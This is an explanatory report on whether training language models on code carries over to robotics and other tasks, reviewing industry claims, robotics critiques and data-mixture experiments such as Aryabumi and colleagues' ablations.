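# Does coding ability carry over to robotics and other domains? The expectation and its tests

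## What would it mean for coding ability to carry over?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, including computer code. Since about 2021, many AI researchers and companies have expected heavy training on code to improve these models' planning and tool use as well as their programming, enough for them to control robots, do other kinds of work and automate machine learning research. This expectation combines several claims that can be true or false independently, and an experiment that settles one may have no bearing on the others.

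### How a language model learns to program

Developers train a model in stages. In the first and largest, pretraining, the model makes predictions about billions or trillions of examples of text, code and often images, while an algorithm adjusts the connections inside the network to reduce its errors. A second stage, post-training, refines the model for particular uses. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when the model is used.

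Most leading companies keep their training recipes private, but the Allen Institute for AI published its full recipe. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, the word fragments a model processes, followed by another 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge. For the larger of the two Olmo 3 models, this training took about 47 days on up to 1,024 chips, and post-training took about nine more days.

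Code is a modest share of the training data for general-purpose models. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) puts it at 7.1% of Olmo 3's first-stage data, and puts code and mathematics together at 15% for SmolLM3, another open model. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives a higher usual range for code, roughly 10% to 30%. Developers include code mainly because they want models that can program, but also because it is cleaner and more regular than most web text, and its strict syntax may improve how a model organises its other output.

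Code is also well suited to reinforcement learning (RL), the part of post-training in which a model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes successful behaviour more likely. *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code*, by a member of the Olmo team, describes training data that pairs each programming problem with a set of test cases. The model writes a Python program to solve the problem and earns a reward if the program passes the tests. Because no person has to mark the answers, developers can run this kind of training on a large scale, as the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) points out. Mathematics has the same advantage, but an essay or a folded shirt is much harder to mark automatically.

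A trained model only produces output. A coding agent writes code, runs it and revises its work. To become one, a model needs a harness, which is software that supplies tools, memory, feedback and rules for acting. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's harness works. It sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as running a command on the computer. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the text so far and queries the model again. This cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model stops requesting tools. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, the harness condenses the history when it grows too long.

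Nothing in this loop is specific to software. If an engineer adds a tool that moves a robot arm, the same loop will operate the arm. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) compares such a model to a puppeteer whose puppet is a robot.

### Three claims and a rival explanation

Researchers call it transfer when training on one kind of task improves performance on another. The training claim is that training a model on code transfers to tasks that involve no code. If this is true, a model pretrained on more code should, other things equal, do better on a logic puzzle or a question about a contract.

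The programming claim is that a model able to write programs can act in other domains by programming the tools and machines found there, much as a human engineer would. This needs no transfer of that sort. In *Project Fetch*, for example, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) plugged a laptop running Claude Opus 4.7 into a four-legged robot and asked the model to get the robot to fetch a beach ball. With a researcher doing little more than approving its commands, the model connected to the camera and the laser sensor, wrote a program to drive the robot, tracked the robot's path and detected the ball. These five steps took it about 12 minutes on average, compared with 264 minutes for a team of non-experts who had worked with an older Claude model the year before. The model then failed at the fetching, because its program could get the robot behind the ball but could not nudge the ball back with any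 control.

The same reasoning applies to other equipment. In August 2026, Anthropic, which develops Claude, described how an agent can operate laboratory devices by writing code files that chain their commands together. The devices then run faster than they would if the agent had to reason about every step.

The research claim, the most indirect of the three, is that coding agents will automate machine-learning research, which will then produce ability in every other domain, including robotics. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that amounts to a small version of this. Language models had a graphics processor and four hours to train a separate neural network to control a legged robot. The models chose the network's design, the training environment and the reward. Some produced competent controllers, GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview most consistently.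 One training job is much less than a research programme, but it shows how a language model can use its programming ability to produce a skill in another network.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. If training on code taught a model only to program, the training claim would be false, but the model might still run a robot dog by writing scripts for it. Similarly, even if agents were very bad at controlling robots today, they might still speed up the research that leads to better robot controllers.

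A simpler alternative to all three is that larger and better-trained models improve at everything at once, so coding and robotics would rise together without either causing the other. Statistics on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, make this plausible. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) examined 77 open models and found that a single dimension accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in their scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) put the figure at 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a weaker pattern in a broader collection of tests, with the first dimension accounting for about half the variation.

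Some of this agreement comes from the choice of models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Comparing a 2019 model with a 2025 model doesn't explain why the newer one does better. The benchmarks in these studies also mostly test question answering, mathematics, programming and computer use, so extending the pattern to robots is an inference.

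Even a perfect correlation between scores would not establish its cause. Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises every score. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to train all of them. Training on code might be a good way to raise the shared ability in the deep world, but in the contingent world progress in coding would not by itself improve other abilities. Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, much smaller dimension of the scores. Several Claude models rank highest on this dimension, which is associated with strength at agent tasks and weakness at vision and advanced mathematics. This is roughly what one would expect if Anthropic had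 concentrated on coding agents.

Project Fetch shows how hard it can be to attribute success in robotics to better coding. Claude Opus 4.1, working alone, could not get past connecting to the robot. Ilie and colleagues attribute the success a year later to "much more general scaling" and say that Anthropic made no concerted effort to improve robotics. They are informed insiders, but they ran no experiment to separate the effect of better coding from that of other improvements.

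### What evidence could tell them apart

| Account | What to compare | What else could produce the result |
|---|---|---|
| Training claim | Models that differ only in how much code they trained on | Unequal amounts of data, or the data that took the place of the code |
| Programming claim | A model with a robot's programming interface, against people or other controllers on the same tasks | Ready-made functions that already contain most of the skill |
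| Research claim | The speed of research with and without coding agents | More chips, money or staff |
| General improvement | Robot results when coding skill changes and other abilities do not | Coding gains that also raise other abilities |

The better way to test the training claim is to train models from scratch and vary the code in their data, because finished models from different companies also differ in size, data and much else. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) faults one earlier experiment for removing code without keeping the total volume of data equal, so its code-free model may simply have learned from less data. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by removing standalone programs from a corpus of about ten trillion tokens and enlarging every other category in proportion. The model with code was better at programming and worse at difficult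 mathematics. This result compares code with the text that replaced it, and it applies only to pure code, because they left in documents that mix code with explanation.

Testing the programming claim requires a different design. In *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), twelve models wrote programs for simulated robots. Seven of the researchers, all with at least two years' experience of robot programming, wrote programs for the same tasks with the same functions, and their programs succeeded 88.5% of the time on average. The human results show what is possible with those functions, so if a model fails where an expert succeeds, the problem is in the model's program. A model's success is harder to interpret, because whoever wrote the functions may have already solved the difficult part.

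Testing the research claim requires measuring a speed-up. One approach is to time research tasks with and without agents. Another is to look for acceleration in the overall trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models and benchmarks on a single scale, partly so that a sudden acceleration would be visible. Acceleration alone would not show that automation was the cause, since a surge in spending on chips could also produce it.

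### The terms of robot control

A robot repeatedly reads its sensors, chooses an action and moves. In robotics, a policy is whatever chooses the action based on the sensor readings, whether it is a few lines of code or a large neural network.

Those actions can be more or less detailed. At the lowest level, a policy sets joint torques, the twisting forces that the motors apply. The robot dog in Berman and colleagues' tests has 12 powered joints and their humanoid has 29, and the policy must coordinate them while gravity and each footfall push the body off balance. An arm on a fixed base is easier to control, and a policy often commands its gripper with seven numbers: three for position, three for rotation and one for how far it opens. Other software works out how the joints must turn to bring the gripper there. Direct control means that a language model chooses each movement or torque itself,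 with no program or other policy in between.

Direct control requires a model to keep up with a robot's control frequency, the number of commands the robot needs each second. Berman and colleagues put the requirement for their legged robots at roughly 83 hertz, or one command every 12 milliseconds. Language models in mid-2026 managed 0.2 to 0.4 hertz, or one command every two and a half to five seconds, so a legged robot would fall before the second command arrived. The researchers therefore paused the simulator while the model computed each command, and their direct-control results show what a model could do if speed were not a constraint. The pause overstates performance less for a stationary arm, which can wait for its next command. A program written in advance largely avoids the problem because it runs at the computer's own speed.

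In code-as-policy, a language model writes the program that the robot runs. Such a program usually calls primitives, which are ready-made functions for seeing or moving. Fu and colleagues compare high-level primitives, which combine a series of operations in one command, with low-level primitives, which leave the model to find the object in the camera image, calculate a reachable grip and put the steps together.

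The main alternative is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a neural network trained on robot demonstrations that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces VLA models to Google's RT-2 of July 2023. Google started with a model that could already read text and images. Over 17 months, workers steered 13 robots by remote control through more than 130,000 tasks, such as opening drawers and picking things up, and Google trained the model on the recordings. Given an image and an instruction, RT-2 produced a string of numbers for the gripper's next position, rotation and opening. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new picture, and the process repeated. VLA models matter here because they are the specialist competitors to general-purpose models, meaning language models not built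 for robotics.

Researchers test all these systems either on real hardware or in simulation. Simulated trials are inexpensive and easy to repeat, so Fu and colleagues could run 100 for every task and condition. A simulator can also give the program the exact position of every object. A real robot must estimate positions from its cameras, and objects slip, so a program that scores well in simulation may not score well on real hardware.

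The usual score is the success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes the whole task. With 100 trials, a measured rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, and a handful of trials can show little more than that the task is possible. The rate also gives no credit for partial progress. In Berman and colleagues' tests, where language models directly controlled a simulated arm, the best model completed 5.5% of its attempts, but newer models were much more likely than older ones to reach the right object and grasp it.

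## Who expected coding to lead to other abilities, who doubted it, and why?

OpenAI worked on robots for several years before it became known for language models. Its best-known robot was a five-fingered hand that unscrambled a Rubik's Cube in October 2019. According to VentureBeat, the neural network that controlled the hand had accumulated 13,000 years of practice, and the best version succeeded in about 20% to 60% of attempts. A year later OpenAI decided to stop working on robots. The decision became public only in July 2021, when Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had led the robotics team, mentioned it in a podcast interview.

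Zaremba's main reason was a shortage of data. In the Weights & Biases interview *What could make AI conscious?*, he said the team had expected to go very far with reinforcement learning on data generated by its own systems. He had since come to believe that pretraining gave a model "100X cheaper IQ points". OpenAI had pretrained GPT-3, its language model at the time, on an enormous amount of text, and robots had no equivalent. Zaremba still believed in the team's approach and thought a robotics company would have continued with it, but OpenAI's aim was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn any task a human can. A spokesperson added that reinforcement learning with human feedback was producing faster progress. VentureBeat suspected that money mattered too, since robotics is expensive and OpenAI had agreed to license technology to Microsoft, which was investing $1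 billion.

Zaremba also said robotics would become workable if somebody found a natural way to collect a lot of data, or if video models became as powerful as text models already were. He expected trouble with the second route, because video takes far more computing power than text and a very large model would struggle to run in real time. The language models that Berman and colleagues tested on legged robots in 2026 had the same speed problem.

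Codex came out in the same year, 2021. It was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on billions of lines of public code, and it powered Copilot, a GitHub product that suggests whole lines of code as programmers type. Zaremba was the last-named author of the paper that introduced it. OpenAI had moved to areas where data was available, and none of the reasons given at the time supports the idea that it chose code as a way back to robots. It did later return to robotics, and by September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, was saying that the company would build humanoid robots, according to Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026).

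### Companies that started with software

Other companies did present code as the way to reach general AI, though for different reasons. Eric Steinberger started Magic in 2022 to automate the software engineering needed to build AGI, according to Sequoia Capital's *Founder Eric Steinberger on Magic’s Counterintuitive Approach to Pursuing AGI*. Magic's undated job advertisement *Software Engineer* describes the most promising path to safe AGI as "automating research and code generation" to improve models. This is the research claim, that code matters because AI developers need it to make better AI, whether or not it teaches a model anything else.

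Poolside's founders, Warner and Kant, have a bolder theory about what programming involves. In an undated statement, *Poolside's journey to AGI*, they write that "the fastest path to AGI is by mastering software development". They argue that a long software project requires a model of the world, reasoning, planning and the weighing of alternatives, and that these make up much of human intelligence. They plan to help developers first, then let anyone build software, and then extend the same abilities "to all other fields". This is close to the training claim. Kant gave a more commercial reason in an interview with the World Economic Forum, where he predicted that software would be the first economically valuable skill in which AI closed the gap with people.

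In March 2025 Reflection AI, whose founders include an early DeepMind engineer, published a similar plan with a narrower goal. *A Path to Superintelligence* (2025) defines superintelligence as an autonomous system that does most cognitive work on a computer. The company planned to build a superhuman coding system first and then use it as a blueprint for other computer work, because it expected the abilities involved to "seamlessly transfer to other computer-driven tasks". This definition excludes robots, so a failure in robotics would not refute the company's prediction.

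Anthropic later gave a more practical account. For *Anthropic’s head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders*, Nolan (2026) interviewed Boris Cherny, who runs the company's coding agent. In Nolan's paraphrase, Anthropic planned to develop strong coding first because it would enable sophisticated tool use and technical customers could test the products before the wider public got them. By then, people with no programming background were using Claude Code to book theatre tickets, file taxes and monitor tomato plants. Anthropic responded with Cowork, a version for non-programmers, which Cherny's team built in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code.

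That sequence fits the programming claim well, because an agent that can write code and run commands can also do errands. But Anthropic made Cowork after users pointed out that its coding tool was really general-purpose, so it is somewhat unclear how much of the plan existed beforehand. Anthropic states the wider expectation cautiously in its economic research, suggesting that activity on Claude Code "may be a preview of where knowledge work is headed". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also connects coding agents to the research claim.

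All four companies had products to sell or staff to recruit, so their statements are good evidence of what they expected but poor evidence that it was true. An academic survey, *If LLM Is the Wizard, Then Code Is the Wand* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), is more useful for understanding the reasoning behind the expectation. It argues that code has helped turn language models into agents and gathers the research that supports this view. It defines code broadly, as any formal language that a machine can execute and a person can read, so even a short menu of ready-made commands counts. Some of its evidence therefore concerns models that choose a tool from a list, which is much easier than writing a program.

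### Code is plentiful and shows how to break down a task

The argument starts with the amount of code available for training. Yang and colleagues compare the volume of code in public repositories such as GitHub to that of the natural-language text used in pretraining. Code also has a structure that most prose lacks. A program sets out its steps in an order that has to work, and it divides a large job into named functions with defined inputs. A model that learns to predict code might learn to divide other problems in the same way.

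The survey cites early comparisons in which models trained on code reasoned better than models trained without it. In its list of open problems, it also concedes that no experiment had directly shown that specific properties of code improve reasoning. In early 2024, the premise that training on code improves reasoning was a plausible explanation for a correlation.

Even if coding ability leads to other abilities, it may not help a robot. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Ken Goldberg (2025), a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. A robot model needs video paired with the motor commands that produced each movement. Such data is rarer, and the largest dataset he knew of held about one year of it. At the current rate of collection,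 he wrote, it would take 100,000 years to produce a robot model with as much data as ChatGPT.

That projection is a way of conveying scale more than a forecast, because companies can add robots. A thousandfold increase in collection would bring it down to a century. Goldberg's more important point is that each obvious shortcut has a flaw:

- In teleoperation, a person steers the robot through a task again and again. The data is accurate, but every hour of it costs an hour of skilled labour.
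- Simulation is cheap and works well for robots that fly or walk. It is unreliable for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it.
- YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people using their hands. Recovering precise three-dimensional finger movements from flat images is still an unsolved problem.

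OpenAI's robot hand illustrates the difference between quantity and quality. The hand had 13,000 years of practice, more than a tenth of Goldberg's figure for text and images, but it often failed at the one puzzle it had practised.

Goldberg's remedy is to put robots to work on narrow jobs and let them collect data as they go. He has a commercial interest in this approach, since he co-founded Ambi Robotics, which gathered 22 years of data in four years of sorting packages. The company's machines combine learned models with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering", such as geometric methods for planning an arm's path. This gives some unintended support to the programming claim. The data gap is an obstacle to training a robot model the way developers train a language model, but an agent that can write and combine the engineered parts needs much less robot data.

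A second objection is that breaking down tasks may not be the difficult part. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it was fairly easy to get computers to adult level at checkers or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. Moravec attributed it to natural selection, which has had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving but very little time to refine abstract thought. Programming exercises abstract thought, so if he is right, poolside's founders overestimate how much of intelligence software contains.

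Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, makes this explanation more precise. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, far too few to specify the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. Evolution must therefore have shaped the brain's design and learning methods, while each person learns the rest. By Erdil's estimate, leading AI systems already train with at least as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years, and with much more data. Erdil infers that where people still do better, they must have better learning methods, and that these should be best for skills that are both ancient and important for survival. The argument depends on rough estimates of the brain's computing power, and Erdil calls it speculative.

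The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology in January 2026, he points out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Thousands of tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing tic-tac-toe, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers leave out both groups because they find them uninteresting, and the remaining tasks then make it look as if whatever is hard for people is easy for machines. Narayanan adds that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning produced a breakthrough in about 2012. On this view, robotics could have a breakthrough at any time, and people whose jobs would be threatened by one are wrong to feel reassured by the paradox.

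His criticism weakens the paradox as a way to predict what AI will be able to do, but it does not support the inference from coding to robots. If nobody can predict which skills will be easy for AI, success at coding is also a weak guide to whether AI can handle objects with a robot gripper.

### Programs can be checked automatically

The companies most emphasised feedback from automatic tests, which let developers run large-scale reinforcement learning, as with Olmo 3. Yang and colleagues describe several ways to turn test results into a training signal. One system they cite assigns a fixed reward to each type of result, with different scores for different kinds of failure. In early 2024 they hypothesised that reinforcement learning would be the best use of such feedback, but thought that designing the rewards still needed significant research.

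Poolside and Reflection AI built their strategies on that hypothesis. Warner and Kant planned to have their model complete millions of tasks in tens of thousands of real software projects, a method they call reinforcement learning from code execution feedback. In *RL for Autonomous Coding*, a talk for Reflection AI, Chowdhery (2025) also said execution feedback is what makes coding unusually useful for scaling up AI.

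Code can be tested automatically, but other kinds of work don't necessarily share this advantage. Narayanan gives the example of legal reasoning. A chess program can play millions of games and learn immediately who won each one, but no system can write millions of legal arguments and get an immediate, accurate assessment of each. If reinforcement learning explains why models became good at code, then fields without a fast, accurate check might improve much more slowly. The companies need something models learn from checkable tasks to carry over to other tasks, and whether it does is in dispute. Reflection AI plans to use feedback from users in real situations as a guide, which takes longer to gather than test results.

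Checking is even slower for physical work, because someone or something has to set up the objects, wait while the robot moves, judge the outcome and put everything back. For RT-2, Google collected roughly 20 demonstrations a day per robot. Those were recordings for a model to imitate, but trial and error on real hardware faces the same limits and also causes breakages. Goldberg reports that even in commercial use, Ambi's sorting machines drop a package a few times an hour and need human help.

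Simulation is the obvious way to recover the advantage, but experts already disagreed about it in 2021. When OpenAI's team closed that year, VentureBeat (2021) reported that some experts believed training in simulation would be enough even for complex tasks such as assembling electronics. Goldberg's evidence suggests that they were right about only some robots. A simulator can score a walking robot's attempts quickly and fairly accurately, so training in simulation may be enough for walking. In grasping and assembly, however, a policy can earn high rewards in the simulator by relying on contacts that would not occur with real objects.

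### Programs can operate almost any tool

In early attempts to give language models tools, engineers built a single tool, such as a search engine, into the system, which consulted it every time before the model wrote anything. Later models could call a tool whenever they needed one, as coding agents do. In their survey, Yang and colleagues trace how researchers extended this method from calculators and calendars to image recognition, audio, web browsing, cars and robots. In one system, Codex answered questions about pictures by writing short Python programs that called vision models. The survey also cites a benchmark of language models as agents in which the models acted through code in seven of the eight settings.

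This premise requires less than the others because the model need not have learned any general skill from code. The tool does the part that the model cannot do. Project Fetch relied on this when Claude drove a robot dog by writing programs for it. Yang and colleagues wrote in early 2024 that the weakness was in choosing the right function and giving it the right inputs. A model often needed worked examples even for simple web pages, where the only actions were clicking, scrolling and moving the mouse.

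A program can only use what the machine provides, however, and in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025, Rodney Brooks argued that robots lack the sense of touch they need for dexterity. Brooks is a veteran roboticist who co-founded a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he competes with the humanoid companies he criticises. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip, and they detect pressure, vibration, stretching and the moment an object starts to slip. No laboratory has built anything close to this for a robot.

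Brooks uses a demonstration from a Swedish laboratory to show what touch contributes to dexterity. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles and drops matches and takes about four times as long, but she eventually succeeds using her eyes and the feeling in the rest of her hand. The demonstration shows that touch makes dexterity fast and dependable, but not that every task requires it.

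He objects to the plan, which he attributes to Tesla and Figure, to teach humanoids with videos of people at work. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text only after engineers had found ways to record, store and replay those signals while preserving what people need from them. No such technology exists for touch, he says, so nobody can collect the right data. Part of this objection doesn't apply to a language model that programs a robot, since the model doesn't have to learn hand movements from video. The lack of sensors is still a problem, though. If the robot's fingers can't detect that a match is slipping, no program can respond until a camera detects it.

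How much Brooks's objection matters depends on the job. He quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who notes that folding towels and T-shirts needs no sense of touch in the fingers and only one to three centimetres of precision. Factories and warehouses already make good use of simple two-fingered grippers and suction cups. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to the promise of a robot that can do any manual job than to the claim that a coding agent could make an ordinary robot arm useful.

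### Debugging teaches a cycle of acting and revising

Programs rarely work the first time, so a programmer runs the code, reads the error, guesses at the cause and changes something. Agents need the same cycle for any long task, and Yang and colleagues argue that running code is a good way for a model to practise it. Researchers have trained models to correct faulty programs using the results of running them. Reflection AI predicts transfer on the same grounds, arguing that a system able to plan, write and refine complex software has learned how to approach other work.

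Much of the survey's evidence, though, concerns agents that improve without further training. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, learns from its failures and stores each skill as code it can run again, but its language model stays the same. Examples like this support the programming claim by showing that the cycle is useful while an agent is working. They can't show that practice at debugging changed the model in a way that carries over to other tasks.

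The survey also notes that noisy feedback can make a model's performance worse, and that code avoids this problem because the same program usually gives the same result. Robots do face the problem, because an identical movement may succeed once and fail the next time due to tiny differences in friction, which Goldberg describes as extremely difficult to measure. A coding agent can also restore a file after a bad edit, but a robot can't undo dropping a glass.

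Brooks also gives some reason to expect coding ability to help with dexterity. Robot-learning researchers usually train a policy that goes straight from the current sensor readings to the next action. Brooks suspects that people handling objects often follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. If he is right, dexterity is partly planning and revision, which a coding agent might do well, provided that the robot's touch sensors supply enough information to detect when the plan needs revising.

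### What each side predicted

Some of these views led to testable forecasts. Misha Laskin, a co-founder of Reflection AI, estimated that "digital AGI", meaning systems with both broad and deep abilities, could be three years away, according to Sequoia Capital's *Reflection AI’s Misha Laskin on the AlphaGo Moment for LLMs*. Brooks expects the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. The table lists each prediction with a result that would count against it.

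| Source | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI | The abilities behind autonomous coding will transfer to other computer work | Models that keep improving at code while their other computer work stalls |
| Warner and Kant | Mastering software will generalise to reasoning and planning in all fields | Training on software that produces little gain outside it |
| Magic | Automating research and coding will produce better models | Capable coding agents that barely speed up research |
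| Erdil | AI will automate software engineering and abstract research before the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons | Robots that take over dexterous trades first |
| Goldberg | For the next few years, the safest way to close the data gap is to combine engineered methods with learning | Reliable general-purpose robots that learn without engineered methods or large amounts of robot data |
| Brooks | Profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away | A profitable deployment before late 2035 |

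These forecasts conflict less than the tone of the debate suggests. Erdil agrees with the coding companies that software will come early, and Goldberg accepts that general-purpose robots will come eventually. Reflection AI promises nothing about robots. Goldberg and Brooks were writing about robots that learn movement from data, and neither made a forecast about a general-purpose language model that writes a robot's program or chooses its movements directly.

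## Does training on code improve a model at tasks without code?

The first evidence that training on code improves a model at tasks without code came from OpenAI's models. In 2022 the company offered researchers one family of models for text and another, Codex, for code. The code models were surprisingly good at some problems that involved no programming, especially those requiring several steps of reasoning.

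### The observations of 2022

In *How does GPT Obtain its Ability?* (2022), Yao Fu, Hao Peng and Tushar Khot tried to trace each ability of ChatGPT and its predecessors to a stage of training. According to *Reading Notes of How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*, they credited fluent writing and basic knowledge to pretraining, the capacity to store a lot of knowledge to the model's size, and the ability to follow instructions to later tuning. They thought training on code was probably the source of complex reasoning, including chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

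*At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2024) mentions two other observations that seemed to fit. The original GPT-3, which had no code training, could not do chain-of-thought reasoning, while Google's PaLM, with 5% code in its training data, could. HELM, a large evaluation of language models, found that one of the Codex models reasoned better than models trained on natural language.

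Madaan, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models of Code are Few-Shot Commonsense Learners*, tested Codex on everyday common sense. In one task, the model received a goal, such as serving pot pies on a plate, and a list of steps, and had to work out which steps depended on which others. The researchers wrote each problem as an unfinished Python program, had Codex complete it, and converted the result into a diagram of the steps.

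They also checked how much of Codex's success came from the model and how much from presenting the problem as a program. The table gives scores out of 100 for identifying the links between steps.

| Model | Examples written as text | Examples written as Python |
|---|---|---|
| Text model | 43.1 | 49.3 |
| Codex | 44.5 | 56.5 |

Codex was only 1.4 points ahead with ordinary text. Most of its advantage appeared when the task looked like code, which suggests that it was good at an unfamiliar problem in a familiar format, a useful benefit of the training but a smaller one than claimed. Results from a second task, drawing diagrams of arguments, supported the claim more. Codex produced a correctly structured diagram from text examples 38% of the time, compared with 33% for the text model.

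### Why these comparisons could not show causation

The models differed in much more than their exposure to code. Madaan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI had not fully disclosed its models' size or training data. According to the reading notes on Yao Fu's analysis, the main Codex model of 2022 probably didn't start from the original GPT-3.

The text model in Madaan's experiment, text-davinci-002, may also have been trained on code. Yao Fu's team wanted to explain the improvement from OpenAI's "001" models to its "002" models, among other things, by training on code. If they were right, Madaan and colleagues were comparing a model trained on a lot of code with one trained on some.

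Open models with published details only partly solve the problem. Meta made Code Llama by training Llama 2 further on code, so Code Llama has seen more data in total, as *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* points out. The comparison also covers only two cases, with and without the extra code, so it does little to help a developer decide whether code should be 10% or 40% of the data. Studies of finished models also disagreed. One found that code training helped models keep track of objects through the changes in a story, while another found no benefit on tests adapted from cognitive psychology.

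Developers began using more code in training before this question was settled. Code rose from 4.5% of the training data for Llama 2 to 17% for Llama 3, according to *To Code, or Not to Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes a consensus among practitioners, based on anecdote, that code was vital to a model's general performance. *Code*, a blog post from Interconnects, also says that code in pretraining seems to matter for answering questions.

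### Adding code at different stages

Ma and colleagues made an early attempt to isolate the effect of training on code. They compared two models of the same size, each with 2.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). One was PanGu, a Chinese model trained only on text. The other was a new model that they trained on a similar 100 gigabytes of text plus 50 gigabytes of Python. They also included a larger PanGu model with 13 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

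| Test | Text only, 2.6 billion | Text and code, 2.6 billion | Text only, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 36.4 | 40.9 | 45.5 |
| Chinese legal exam | 27.0 | 28.7 | 27.0 |
| Science questions | 45.9 | 46.1 | 45.2 |
| Analogies | 32.2 | 36.1 | 35.5 |

The model trained with code beat the text model of the same size on all four tests and the much larger text model on three, but most of the gains were small. The logic scores are all multiples of 1/22, which suggests that the test had 22 questions. If so, the improvement from 36.4% to 40.9% was one more correct answer.

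The design is also flawed. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* reports that the model with code trained on about 42 billion tokens and the small text model on about 26.5 billion, and that some of their training settings differed. Any of the gains could have come from the additional training rather than the code.

Ma and colleagues also tried adding code later, during instruction tuning, when a model learns from examples of requests and good responses. With code among the examples, the small text model improved at logic and law but got worse at science and analogies. They concluded that general reasoning benefits more from code in pretraining. Programming benefited most from code at both stages. On a test of writing short Python programs, the small model scored 24.9 with code at both stages, compared with 5.6 with code only in instruction tuning.

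The model pretrained with code did worse on some other tasks, so the summary's claim that code caused almost no harm is a generous reading of the paper's results. On a Chinese reading-comprehension test, the score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 15.3 to 8.7 when code was included. The model with code was also one to two points worse on two tests of whether one sentence follows from another.

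### Replacing text with code

Aryabumi and colleagues controlled the amount of data and worked on a much larger scale, pretraining 64 models. To keep most code out of the text-only models' training data, they removed GitHub and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites with a lot of programming content.

In their simplest experiment, they trained six models with 470 million parameters from scratch, each on 200 billion tokens with a different share of code. A model with 25% code was trained on 50 billion tokens of code and 150 billion of text. The table gives changes for four of the six models, relative to the model with no code.

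| Code (billion tokens) | Text (billion tokens) | Reasoning in ordinary language | Knowledge of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | baseline | baseline |
| 50 | 150 | +3.4% | −3.4% |
| 150 | 50 | performance maintained | −31% |
| 200 | 0 | −18.3% | −86% |

These percentages are relative. If the text-only model answered 50 out of 100 reasoning questions correctly, a gain of 3.4% would bring it to about 52. Replacing a quarter of the text with code helped reasoning slightly and reduced the model's knowledge by a similar proportion. Even replacing three-quarters of the text did not make the model worse at reasoning. Knowledge declined much more, presumably because code rarely contains facts such as who wrote a novel or where a river ends.

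The effect was larger when the researchers changed the order of the data. One model trained on 200 billion tokens of code and then on 200 billion tokens that were 90% text. It scored 8.8% higher on reasoning than a model trained on 400 billion tokens of text. A model trained on half code and half text throughout scored only 3.2% higher, although its share of code was similar. Code seems to have helped most when it came before text. But the text-only model trained in one continuous run, so some of the 8.8% may have come from training in two stages.

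Another recipe started with an equal mixture of code and text and continued mainly with text. It improved reasoning by 8.2% and knowledge by about 4%, so code does not always involve a trade-off between the two. Code also helped both in the final stage of pretraining, when developers often train briefly on their best data. Aryabumi and colleagues tried this stage with and without code. When code made up 20% of the data, reasoning improved by 3.6% and knowledge by 10.1%, relative to the model before this stage. Without code, reasoning did not improve and knowledge rose by only 3.1%.

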